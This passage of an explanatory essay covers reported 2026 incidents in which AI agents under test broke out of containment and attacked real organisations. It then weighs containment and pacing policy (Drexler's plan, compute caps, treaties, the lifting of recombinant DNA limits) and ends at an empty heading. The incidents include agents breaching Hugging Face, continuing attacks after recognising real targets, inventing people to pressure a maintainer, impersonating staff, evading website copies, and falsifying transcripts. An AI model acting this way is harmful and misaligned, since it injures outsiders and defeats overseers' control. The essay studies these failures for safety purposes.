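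Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they searched Hugging Face's datasets for material that would help them pass the test, which made them seem to be stealing answers. Some agents had mistakenly been given tasks that required them to exploit a weakness nobody could have exploited. They could already produce the right flags by other means, but they believed that the scorer would read their records and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never included such a check.

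*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) relates that OpenAI discovered its own agents were behind the attack only after it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed, or failed to act on, several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The news site CyberScoop dates the behaviour behind the attack to May, more than two months earlier.

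The outside investigation also had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and examined only the week of the attack, not the earlier incidents. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they considered often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they said the report disclosed any removals important to their conclusions. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they checked, always on a small scale. Babcock and colleagues had wanted containers to keep such records out of a tested system's reach to prevent this kind of tampering.

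### Tests that were open to the internet

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access and found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, with the first break-in in April. In every case the model's instructions described its environment as a simulation with no internet connection, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that ran the test environment.

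The three cases involved six runs:

- **Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target. They obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs the model eventually recognised that the company was real, and it carried on.
- **One run of Mythos 5** published malicious software, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. The model had reasoned early on that publishing the software would be wrong if the internet were real, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.
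- **One run of an unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic found all three cases within two days of starting its review and took another three days to notify those affected. Neither of the two organisations it reached had noticed anything.

Google's case looks similar. In a test in May, Gemini guessed its way into the websites of three real companies, which it treated as part of the exercise. Google says that the model stopped each time, and calls the episode "mistaken identity". Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026) reports that Google disclosed the episode only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked, because the company did not regard it as misalignment, meaning a model pursuing something its developers did not want.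 Irregular ran this test too. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026) names Meta as another customer whose models were in Irregular's simulated networks when some of those networks were connected to the real internet.

Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability. It found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of its 122 runs. In the worst case, according to the institute, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. The institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. They found no evidence of lasting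 harm.

No agent escaped from its sandbox, as the institute points out, because none tried to reach the institute's other systems. But containment should also keep a dangerous system's effects inside a chosen space, and these effects reached strangers. The staff expected the agents not to harm outsiders, but nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone.

### Disclosures since September

Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. On 15 October, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, said AI companies had reported models breaking into Indian organisations during tests. The agency did not name the companies or the victims. According to The Indian Express' *Bypassing firewalls, AI agents accessed data of Indian firms*, the models read business records, including personal data. The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026) reports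 that no victim had detected the intrusion. It also reports that OpenAI had apologised for an agent's attack on an Australian government website.

Later that month, AI agents attacked an organisation that studies AI. Trajectory Labs, a research company, was testing whether agents would break rules when given an impossible task. It asked them to find the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them not to give up. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, an Italian news report, says that about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, which runs the mathematics test, on 20 October. Epoch AI noticed and set up a decoy, which received 36,411 requests in three hours. It also gave the agents a way to message its staff, and some of the 487 messages they sent claimed to come from Epoch AI's own employees.

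The two organisations then moved the test to a copy of the website. On 23 October some agents worked out that it was a copy and got back to the real one. When the testers blocked that route, an agent found another. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI did not verify this. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports that no agent reached private data. Trajectory Labs accepted that its procedures had been inadequate.

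Containment failures are not confined to large developers. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes how an independent researcher's AI hacking tool left its test environment and downloaded customer data from WorkOS, an American software company. The data included names, telephone numbers and sales conversations. The first confirmed access was on 25 October. Five days later, after the download had finished, an employee noticed unusually heavy use of the system. The researcher came forward and said that it was an accident and that he had deleted the data. Outside investigators confirmed that his tool was responsible, but nobody has explained publicly how it got out.

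### What the rates mean

Three cases in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. If runs were independent and the rate stayed the same, the chance of at least one more case in another 50,000 runs would be

1 − (1 − 1/47,000)^50,000 ≈ 65 per cent.

With only three cases, the estimate is very uncertain. The data are compatible with rates from about one in 228,000 runs to one in 16,000, so the chance of another case in 50,000 runs ranges from about 20 to 96 per cent. The estimate also depends on what counts as a failure. Six runs broke into real systems, and counting each of them gives a rate of one in 23,500 and an 88 per cent chance of another in 50,000 runs. But four of the six attacked the same company in the same scenario, so they were hardly independent. The Hugging Face attack is even harder to count because about 700 agents carried out a single breach.

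The rate is also unlikely to stay the same. Anthropic began testing its models' hacking abilities in February 2025, but the earliest breach it found was in April 2026. The older models may have been less able to exploit an open connection, or the connections may have been open only recently. Either way, an average over all the runs understates the danger in the latest ones.

The AI Security Institute's figure of 10 in 122 runs is 8 per cent, almost 4,000 times Anthropic's rate. The two rates measure different things, so they can't be used to compare how careful the two organisations are.

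The largest difference is probably internet access. All of the institute's runs had it, whereas Anthropic's 141,006 runs were those in which a model could have obtained it, and the company did not say how many were actually connected. If one in a hundred were, six breaches in about 1,400 connected runs would be a rate of 0.4 per cent, far closer to the institute's figure. The institute also counted attempts, most of which failed, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins.

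Both organisations switched off the filters that normally block misuse, so the missing filters do little to explain the gap between their rates. Because the filters were off, neither rate applies to a product on sale. Anthropic thinks its usual safeguards would have blocked what its models did. OpenAI (2026), in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, makes the weaker claim that its product safeguards would have detected the attack as unsafe.

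The rate of unsanctioned actions also differed between models. Mythos 5 took them in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3 per cent), and the other five models in none of 44. These figures are less informative than they look because the runs were not all independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website that later agents found and used, and the four runs that attacked one company also influenced each other or shared a cause.

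Finally, the two organisations searched differently. The institute's staff could examine 122 runs closely after an alarm had alerted them to a problem. Anthropic had to search more than a thousand times as many, some of them months old, without an alarm. A search on that scale will miss some breaches, so one in 47,000 is a minimum. If the review found half of the breaches, the true rate was one in 23,500. If the fourth case that Anthropic disclosed came from the same runs, the known rate is already one in 35,000.

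Published cases give only a minimum count of containment failures. A person with SARS goes to hospital, but most organisations that AI agents broke into noticed nothing, so the public learned of a breach only if the tester looked for it and chose to report it. Google had chosen not to report. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers discovering more websites where agents had gathered, after Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had traded test answers on an abandoned German wiki. METR had by then documented 44 incidents of agents defying their users, breaking out of tests or faking results, according to The Decoder, though only some of these were containment failures. Adding up the published cases could also count some victims twice, because the unnamed victims in India may be organisations that an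 AI company had already mentioned.

### Whether to blame the tests or the models

Anthropic described its three cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. Its models had been told to break into something, and wrongly told that everything they could reach was simulated. Clearly stating which systems were in scope might have prevented the attacks. Google gave much the same explanation.

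The contractor Irregular was involved in breaches at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so one firm's mistakes may account for a good part of the recorded breaches. If so, these companies' breaches are not independent evidence about their models. But Irregular did not run the tests at the AI Security Institute, and Trajectory Labs and the researcher behind the WorkOS breach had their own arrangements. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of OpenAI's internal tests.

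The Hugging Face attack is also the best evidence for blaming the models. OpenAI's agents had to get past barriers, and Wijk and colleagues quote agents that recognised the attack as outside their task and gave reasons for joining it anyway. OpenAI itself concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, calls such conduct "genie behavior", meaning that an agent fulfils a request as stated and ignores what the person obviously meant. His *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) applies the term to the British institute's agents too.

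The cases are easier to compare side by side.

| Case | How the agents reached outsiders | Evidence that they recognised a limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | They broke through the isolation | Agents noted that the attack was out of scope |
| Anthropic | Testers left a connection open by mistake | One model carried on after recognising a real target, one talked itself out of the idea, and one stopped |
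| Google | They found real websites during a test | Google says the model stopped |
| AI Security Institute | Testers opened the connection deliberately | Mixed, according to the institute |
| Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI | They got round successive restrictions | Some left a copy of the website for the real one |

Configuration explains Google's case well and most of Anthropic's, but not why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it had recognised as real. Anthropic notes that in two of the four runs the model decided the company must be part of the exercise. That is a poor excuse, and a human tester who reasoned this way would probably be fired.

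Impossible tasks are a more interesting explanation because they appear in three of the cases. OpenAI's tasks were impossible because of faults in the test, while Trajectory Labs set impossible tasks on purpose. At the AI Security Institute, badly written instructions sometimes led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. This pressure may well push agents towards breaking rules, and testers can remove much of it by checking that each task has a solution. But the explanation is incomplete, because the institute also found unsanctioned actions in runs where the agent had everything it needed to succeed honestly.

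A controlled experiment would settle more than these accidents can. Testers could give the same model the same simulated task with and without a clear limit, and count how often it takes unsanctioned actions. AISI has begun similar work. In September it published an evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on simulated software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. Nobody outside the simulation was at risk, and an open connection cannot explain the difference between the models. The result is also evidence that newer models are not reliably better behaved, at least across different companies, although in Anthropic's cases only the newest model stopped by itself.

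The two explanations call for different fixes, but testers can make both. Like Siddik, CERT-In advised developers to close unneeded connections and list permitted targets. It also recommended that a run stop automatically if the agent contacted an outside system, and that an independent operator be able to end it. These measures would have prevented the accidents with open connections and made the deliberate breaches harder. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will be enough as agents become more capable.

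A test that the AI Security Institute reported in December gives some support to that doubt. The institute had built a new, much better defended simulated network with help from a security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review its design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network in every run they completed. A misconfigured router helped them by letting them reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the machines in front of them. The agents stayed inside the simulation this time, so it was not a breach. But specialists had checked the network only months after the July incidents and still left an opening that the models found.

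## Keeping competitors within the limits

A sealed laboratory protects nobody if a competitor builds the same technology without one. Drexler relied on the leading developer to prevent this and assumed it would mean well. A malicious leading developer could skip the sealed laboratories and use its assemblers as weapons, and nothing in his plan would stop it.

### Drexler's three tactics

The well-meaning developer would give away the products of limited assemblers, so that few people would have a reason to build unrestricted ones. It would also destroy the records of how it made its first assemblers and use its lead to build active shields before anyone caught up.

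Destroying the records might work because early assemblers would build the later ones. A rival who took apart an advanced machine would see its structure, but not how to make the first one with ordinary chemistry. But the secrecy would also prevent outside scientists from checking the early work for mistakes. AI companies have less to hide, because their competitors know most of their methods and researchers often move between companies. The main secret is the finished model, and Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated groups of computers to make theft harder, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

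Giving products away also works less well when the developer is a business. People can use a powerful model over the internet without holding a copy, much as Drexler's public could own a limited assembler. But the company charges for the service, and its income attracts competitors. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, which gives others a strong reason to build similar models.

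Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, supports Drexler's third tactic. He said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But Drexler wanted the leading developer to use up its lead building defences, which a developer that puts everything into staying ahead has no time to do.

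Drexler expected these tactics only to delay rivals, because stopping them for good would take totalitarian policing. The delay has to last only until the defences are ready, so the length of the lead matters a great deal.

### How much delay a lead can buy

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimates that the top American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by about four months. A company that stops work while a rival continues at the same speed loses a day of its lead for every day it waits.

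| Length of the delay | Position against a rival 4 months behind | Position against a rival 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 3.5 months ahead | 11.5 months ahead |
| Six weeks | 2.6 months ahead | 10.6 months ahead |
| One year | 8 months behind | Level |
| Two years | 20 months behind | 12 months behind |

A company can therefore take a two-week pause, like the one OpenAI announced in August, and still be ahead of the open-weight models, but not the "extra year or two" that Amodei asks for. Even if all the American companies stopped together, a year's pause would use up their entire lead over China, by the most generous estimate of that lead.

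The subtraction is somewhat pessimistic. Rivals that partly copy the leader will slow down when it gives them nothing new to copy. Some work can also continue during a delay. Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, but its smaller experiments continue and will recover some of the lost time. Amodei still called the delay "very substantial" for such a close race.

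Anthropic has adopted a narrower kind of delay as well. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it does not use that model for research on more capable successors, although safety work may go ahead. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. Research continues during the wait, but without the new model's help. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast, a wait of *w* days costs

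*w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

If the model would speed up research by a quarter, a 14-day wait delays research by about 3 days and a 90-day wait delays it by 18. If the model would double the speed, the delays are 7 and 45 days. The wait delays research most when a new model is a large advance, which is also when people most need time to study it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is understandable, because a company that is level with its rivals falls behind as soon as it pauses, and the dangerous model gets built anyway. But it removes the commitment when the race is closest, so two level companies with the same policy could both continue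 past the point where each thought it should stop.

Anthropic has nevertheless delayed work without a large lead. Amodei wrote in October that holding back the Mythos model from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. The post objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for training the next model or will see when training starts. It accepts that Anthropic did delay something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A reader can reasonably treat that disclosure as evidence, but a competitor deciding whether to slow down too would want to check for itself.

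### One project instead of several

A government could end the race between its own companies by combining their work into a single project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the United States might do this without making matters worse, and takes no position on whether it should. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act might let the government claim so much of the country's computing power that nobody else could train a leading model, though lawyers dispute how far the act goes.

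Most of her seven safeguards concern who learns of a danger and who can stop the work. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever a model showed any ability on a set list, and whenever the effective computation behind it grew by a set factor. When she wrote, company policies set that factor at 2 for OpenAI, 4 for Anthropic and 6 for Google DeepMind. If effective computation grew a hundredfold, a factor of 2 would trigger six reports and a factor of 6 would trigger two.

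Urgent warnings would travel by a special channel modeled on CRITIC, a system American intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff could also call a halt themselves, or dissent anonymously through a representative. Before each new stage, the project would have to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the work was safe enough to continue. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could refuse to let the project train the next model.

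Drexler left his leading developer to supervise itself, so these safeguards fill a gap. They do less about foreign competitors. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a division to follow rivals' progress and prepare for crises, such as the theft of a model or another country reaching AGI first. She also wants the project's leaders to be free to give up the race if they find they cannot continue safely. That would be hard if the government had funded the project in order to win. In 2024 a US commission on relations with China had already urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, and other governments would probably take such a project as a reason to hurry.

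### Checking a limit through the chips

Aguirre would rather hold every country to the same caps on computation. The United States and China would each have to decide, for its own reasons, that it did not want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They and other countries could then make an agreement, with international bodies to set common standards and perhaps to review developers' safety cases. Each side would need proof that the other was complying, and Aguirre thinks the chips can supply it. Many phones already contain hardware that accepts only approved software, and makers of AI chips could use similar features in several ways:

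- A chip could establish its own location and shut down if someone moved it.
- It could refuse to connect to any chip not on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster.
- It could carry a licence for a fixed amount of computation and stop when the licence ran out.
- It could keep a model from running above a set speed.
- It could produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and computation that went into a model.

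Aguirre says current chips have the hardware for a first version. Regulators would need only a few large companies to cooperate, and he thinks intrusive surveillance would be unnecessary.

Some arithmetic supports him, at least at first. If a developer hid 1,000 H100 chips, running at a combined 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, they would need about 32 years to reach his cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 chips could reach it in 116 days, but the chips alone would draw about 70 megawatts, which is hard to hide. The approved lists would make it difficult to join many small clusters into a large one.

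Better methods would gradually remove this protection. Suppose the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of 3 a year. By the end of the second year, the hidden 1,000 chips would need 3.5 years to get the results that the original cap allowed, and by the end of the fourth, less than five months. Inspectors would then be looking for something the size of a server room. This is close to the problem Drexler saw with assemblers, which could be developed in a hidden workshop, and it would require much more of the policing he feared.

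American policy may also weaken the arrangement. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own supply. He thought it was many years behind. The restrictions may lengthen the American lead for now. But if China succeeds in building its own supply, chips will no longer come only from a few companies that cooperate with Washington, and any check built into chips would need Chinese manufacturers to take part.

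### A treaty to halt work on superintelligence

The most ambitious plans would stop everyone, including the leading developer. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons to propose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. A later version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of training until development could go ahead without catastrophic risk. People could still use today's safe applications.

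The draft covers research as well as training. It would prohibit work that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. A method for training powerful models on a few hundred ordinary chips, for example, would presumably be prohibited for the second reason, because inspectors could no longer find violators by looking for large clusters. Restricting research addresses the weakness in a cap on computation, but it has serious drawbacks. Research on methods is harder to monitor than chips because it takes place in offices and on ordinary computers, and much of it has harmless uses.

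One clear advantage of a halt over Drexler's plan is that nobody has to trust the leading developer. But a halt needs far more agreement, and Scher and colleagues say the political will does not yet exist.

### What companies and governments have agreed

In July 2026, staff at the main Western AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the number of signatories at roughly 1,300 in *Import AI 467*. They included Anthropic's chief executive, as well as chief scientists or founders from Google and OpenAI. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but the statement did not commit anyone to slowing down.

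Amodei went further in an essay on 12 September. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the three steps he proposed. Companies would let outside evaluators work alongside their staff, democratic governments and industry would regulate the pace together, and the United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind voiced support the same day.

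Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' products sued them. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that rivals who agree to develop more slowly break antitrust law, because customers get less for their money. The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government to "at least enable" such discussions. According to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026), lawyers at the American firm Vinson & Elkins think that joint safety tests are lawful but that a pact to slow innovation would be hard to defend. A company that slows down alone loses its lead, and companies that agree to slow down together may lose in court. A law that set the pace for all of them would avoid both problems.

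No such law exists. On 29 September the leading companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and gives them no immunity from lawsuits. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an early December Axios article, reports no new legislation and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's essay.

In late September, the United States and China announced plans for a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before the leaders met again in November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After the meeting, he announced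 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks mentions this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", as Frudd reported in *Bessent* (2026), while Bessent insisted that the United States must stay ahead.

An incident channel could still be useful. If agents from one country broke into the other's systems during a test, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. But neither government has accepted a limit on what it may develop or a way for the other to check its compliance.

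On 30 November the companies asked for limits again. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for a law that would apply only to the leading developers. Besides the waiting period, he wants risk assessments before training begins, independent tests, and outside evaluators in every company. He also wants regulators to block models that pass certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to a cap on computation, although he proposes no specific levels. OpenAI's leaders suggested shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Meanwhile, Google had released four new Gemini models since mid-October.

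Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further, with a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he does not want authoritarian states to develop superintelligence first. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that some kind of law may become more likely in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Trump would still have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto.

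### Whether technologies always spread

Some people think that all such efforts are futile. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, calls it a seemingly immutable law that every foundational technology becomes cheaper and spreads. In *Containment for AI* (2024), he gives the example of the printing press. Europe had one press in the 1440s and, about 50 years later, around 1,000. Similarly, Carl Benz had sold only 69 cars eight years after inventing a practical one, but the world now has more than two billion internal combustion engines. Suleyman regards nuclear weapons as at best "a very partial and uneasy exception".

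Suleyman's examples cannot establish the law, because a technology becomes foundational by spreading, so his list would leave out any that people had held back. Eventual spread is also not much of an objection to Drexler, who expected it and wanted only to delay it. Suleyman himself still wants treaties, licences and audits to keep AI under control as it spreads.

The history of encryption is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to restrict AI, because the US government tried seriously to restrict encryption and failed. In 1954 it classed encryption as a munition, which made exporting it without permission a crime. But banks came to need encryption to transfer money. In the late 1970s academics published methods that let strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, and in the early 1990s Phil Zimmermann, a programmer, put a free encryption program on the internet. Opponents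 of the controls printed the algorithms on T-shirts. A federal court ruled in 1996 that computer source code is protected speech, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions.

Nuclear weapons, which are easier to inspect for, have spread much more slowly. Eighty years after the first test, nine countries have them. Even so, an early attempt to limit them by agreement failed. In 1946 the United States, which was then the only nuclear power and considered itself well-meaning, offered to give up its weapons once an international system could stop anyone else from building them. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, and it tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test.

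The treaties on biological and chemical weapons suggest how much inspection matters. The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, has no verification system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff for about two decades. In 1979, anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory killed people in Sverdlovsk. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has its own inspectors, who have verified the destruction of declared stockpiles. Chemical factories are also easier to inspect than germ cultures, so the treaties' terms don't explain all of the difference in results.

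Scientists have also restrained themselves for short periods. Researchers largely observed the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA and the 2012 pause on transmissible bird flu. Both fields were small, and their members knew one another. Soviet scientists, however, continued recombinant DNA experiments during the first pause.

Training a leading AI model takes scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors have something to look for, as they do with nuclear weapons. A finished model is more like encryption software, because it is a file that anyone can copy, though running the largest models is still expensive. A limit is therefore most likely to work before a developer publishes a model. AI is harder to limit than nuclear weapons in one respect, because AI companies would give up a large and growing market, while no company sells bombs to the public.

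### The danger of concentrated power

Drexler's plan would leave one developer with unrestricted assemblers, while everyone else had limited ones and no record of how to make more. If that developer stopped meaning well, nobody else could resist it. Drexler feared what a state might do once machines could replace its workers and soldiers, and his tactics would make such a state very hard to challenge. Each side also assumes good intentions only of itself. Amodei does not want an authoritarian state to lead, and the Chinese government has just as little reason to trust an American company.

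A central project would make this worse unless someone could restrain it. Hastings-Woodhouse includes power grabs by insiders among the emergencies the project should plan for. Her board would help, especially if only Congress could dismiss its members, but the board, the auditors and the people they supervise would all belong to one government. She also wants the project to plan how it would use a decisive advantage without violence and without taking away other countries' sovereignty. She concedes that this may be impossible, in which case the project should turn to diplomacy.

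Critics raise a similar objection to Amodei's law. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains that Amodei devotes pages to making AI trustworthy but none to the officials who could switch it off. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, calls the plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford rules that would ruin small ones. Amodei answers Sacks by exempting smaller companies, but a new company would face the full cost once it caught up with the leaders. His answer to Le Pogam is less complete. He would spread some of the authority by letting states add stricter rules and keeping companies liable for the harm they cause, but a federal agency could still decide who may train a model.

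Checks built into chips raise the same problem more directly. Whoever issues the licences could withhold them from a political opponent or a rival country, and a hospital that relied on the chips would lose the use of them too. Aguirre would let regulators see only how much computing takes place, with software that anyone can inspect. This protects privacy, but it does not settle who may refuse a licence. If several governments each held part of the key, none could switch off the others' machines alone, but each might be able to block a decision that the rest thought urgent.

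Having no limits would not necessarily spread power either. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump said in November, using his preferred term for AI, superintelligence. If he is right, an open race also ends with one winner, probably one that has spent less time on safety. Anthropic stays near the front partly to set an example of responsible conduct, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that staying there also encourages others to race.

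A halt that bound everyone would give no developer such an advantage, but it would give great power to whoever enforced it. That power would have to grow as training became cheaper and inspectors had to search smaller buildings. Legislators could reduce the risk by making the authority expire after a few years unless they voted to renew it, and by letting courts review each refusal. These safeguards are ordinary in a democracy, but they offer much less protection where the same people control the courts and the inspectors, and a worldwide halt would have to include such countries.

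## Deciding when to lift the limits

Legislators who make a limit expire after a few years still need a way to judge whether to renew it. A limit can reasonably end because the hazard proves smaller than feared, because a defence is ready, because somebody shows that the work can go ahead safely, or because waiting means giving up too much. It also matters who weighs the evidence, since the people who know most about a technology usually want to keep developing it.

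### Recombinant DNA

Between 1979 and 1982 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) removed most of the restrictions it had placed on recombinant DNA in 1976. The agency acted on the advice of a standing committee, which by then included more people from outside the field.

Much of the evidence concerned K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that most experiments used. In June 1977, infectious disease specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into a germ that caused epidemics. The strain had lived in laboratories for decades and lost several abilities that a germ needs. When volunteers swallowed it, it soon disappeared from their guts. Biologists also discovered that year that many animal genes contain extra stretches that bacteria cannot remove, so a bacterium carrying a raw fragment of animal DNA seldom makes a working animal protein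 from it.

In an experiment close to what Drexler later proposed, biologists built the kind of organism they feared inside a sealed laboratory and tested it. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into weakened *E. coli* under maximum containment. Their team fed the living bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. A tiny amount of the virus itself will infect a mouse, but the bacteria carrying its DNA on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, infected none. Some other preparations, containing two joined copies of the viral DNA, did cause infections, and critics argued that the results did not justify looser rules.

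The NIH loosened its limits on recombinant DNA research in stages. In January 1979 it lowered the containment level for many experiments and exempted some altogether. By 1980 most work with the K-12 strain of E. coli needed only P1 containment, or ordinary good practice, though some of the same experiments had needed P4, the strictest level, four years earlier. In 1981 the NIH exempted most K-12 work, and in 1982 it replaced the remaining prohibitions with case-by-case review. David Baltimore, one of the organisers of the Asilomar conference, had by then joined a proposal to make the rules voluntary, but the NIH's advisory committee kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH money.

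The NIH had a conflict of interest, because it funded the research it was regulating. But it loosened the rules first for the strain it knew best, and it could have stopped at any stage if something had gone wrong. The epidemic that people feared has not happened in more than 40 years.

### Active shields

Drexler's condition for lifting the limits was a working defence. Molecular machines throughout the environment would act as an active shield, dealing with dangerous replicators much as white blood cells deal with germs. The 1991 chapter on the Foresight Institute's website describes hypothetical "ecosystem protectors" outdoors and immune machines inside the body.

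A shield has to destroy replicators faster than they multiply. At the speed in Drexler's illustration, each machine makes one copy every 1,000 seconds. If the shield destroys a fraction *d* of them in each such round, the number left is

2 × (1 − *d*) times the number before.

The shield therefore eliminates the replicators only if *d* is more than half. A million replicators are gone in about 17 hours if it destroys 60 per cent in each copying period, but grow to a billion in less than 11 hours if it destroys 40 per cent. A replicator would probably copy itself more slowly in a forest than in a bottle of ideal chemicals, which would give the shield more time, but it would still have to destroy more than half in each copying period.

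Drexler thought a shield could win partly because immune systems have a record of success, and partly because the shield's machines would have the advantage of already being in place and supplied. The builders would also have a large lead in design work. With automated engineering, they could test attacks and defences against each other many times before anyone outside had an unrestricted assembler.

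These are reasons to expect success, but nobody has built a shield or the replicators it would fight. Immune systems also lose often, even against germs that cannot plan. An attacker who obtained a sample of the shield could study it in private and keep redesigning a replicator until the shield missed it. The lead in design lasts only as long as the limits do, so it gives no reason to expect success after they end. A shield might also attack harmless things, as an immune system does in an allergy, and it would be hard to remove from the world's soil and water.

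The 1991 chapter suggests that the work might take several decades, or a few years with help from "smart machines", but it sets no test that a shield must pass before people lift the limits. Contests in sealed laboratories could not serve as that test, because they can show only that a shield is not ready.

### Gain-of-function research

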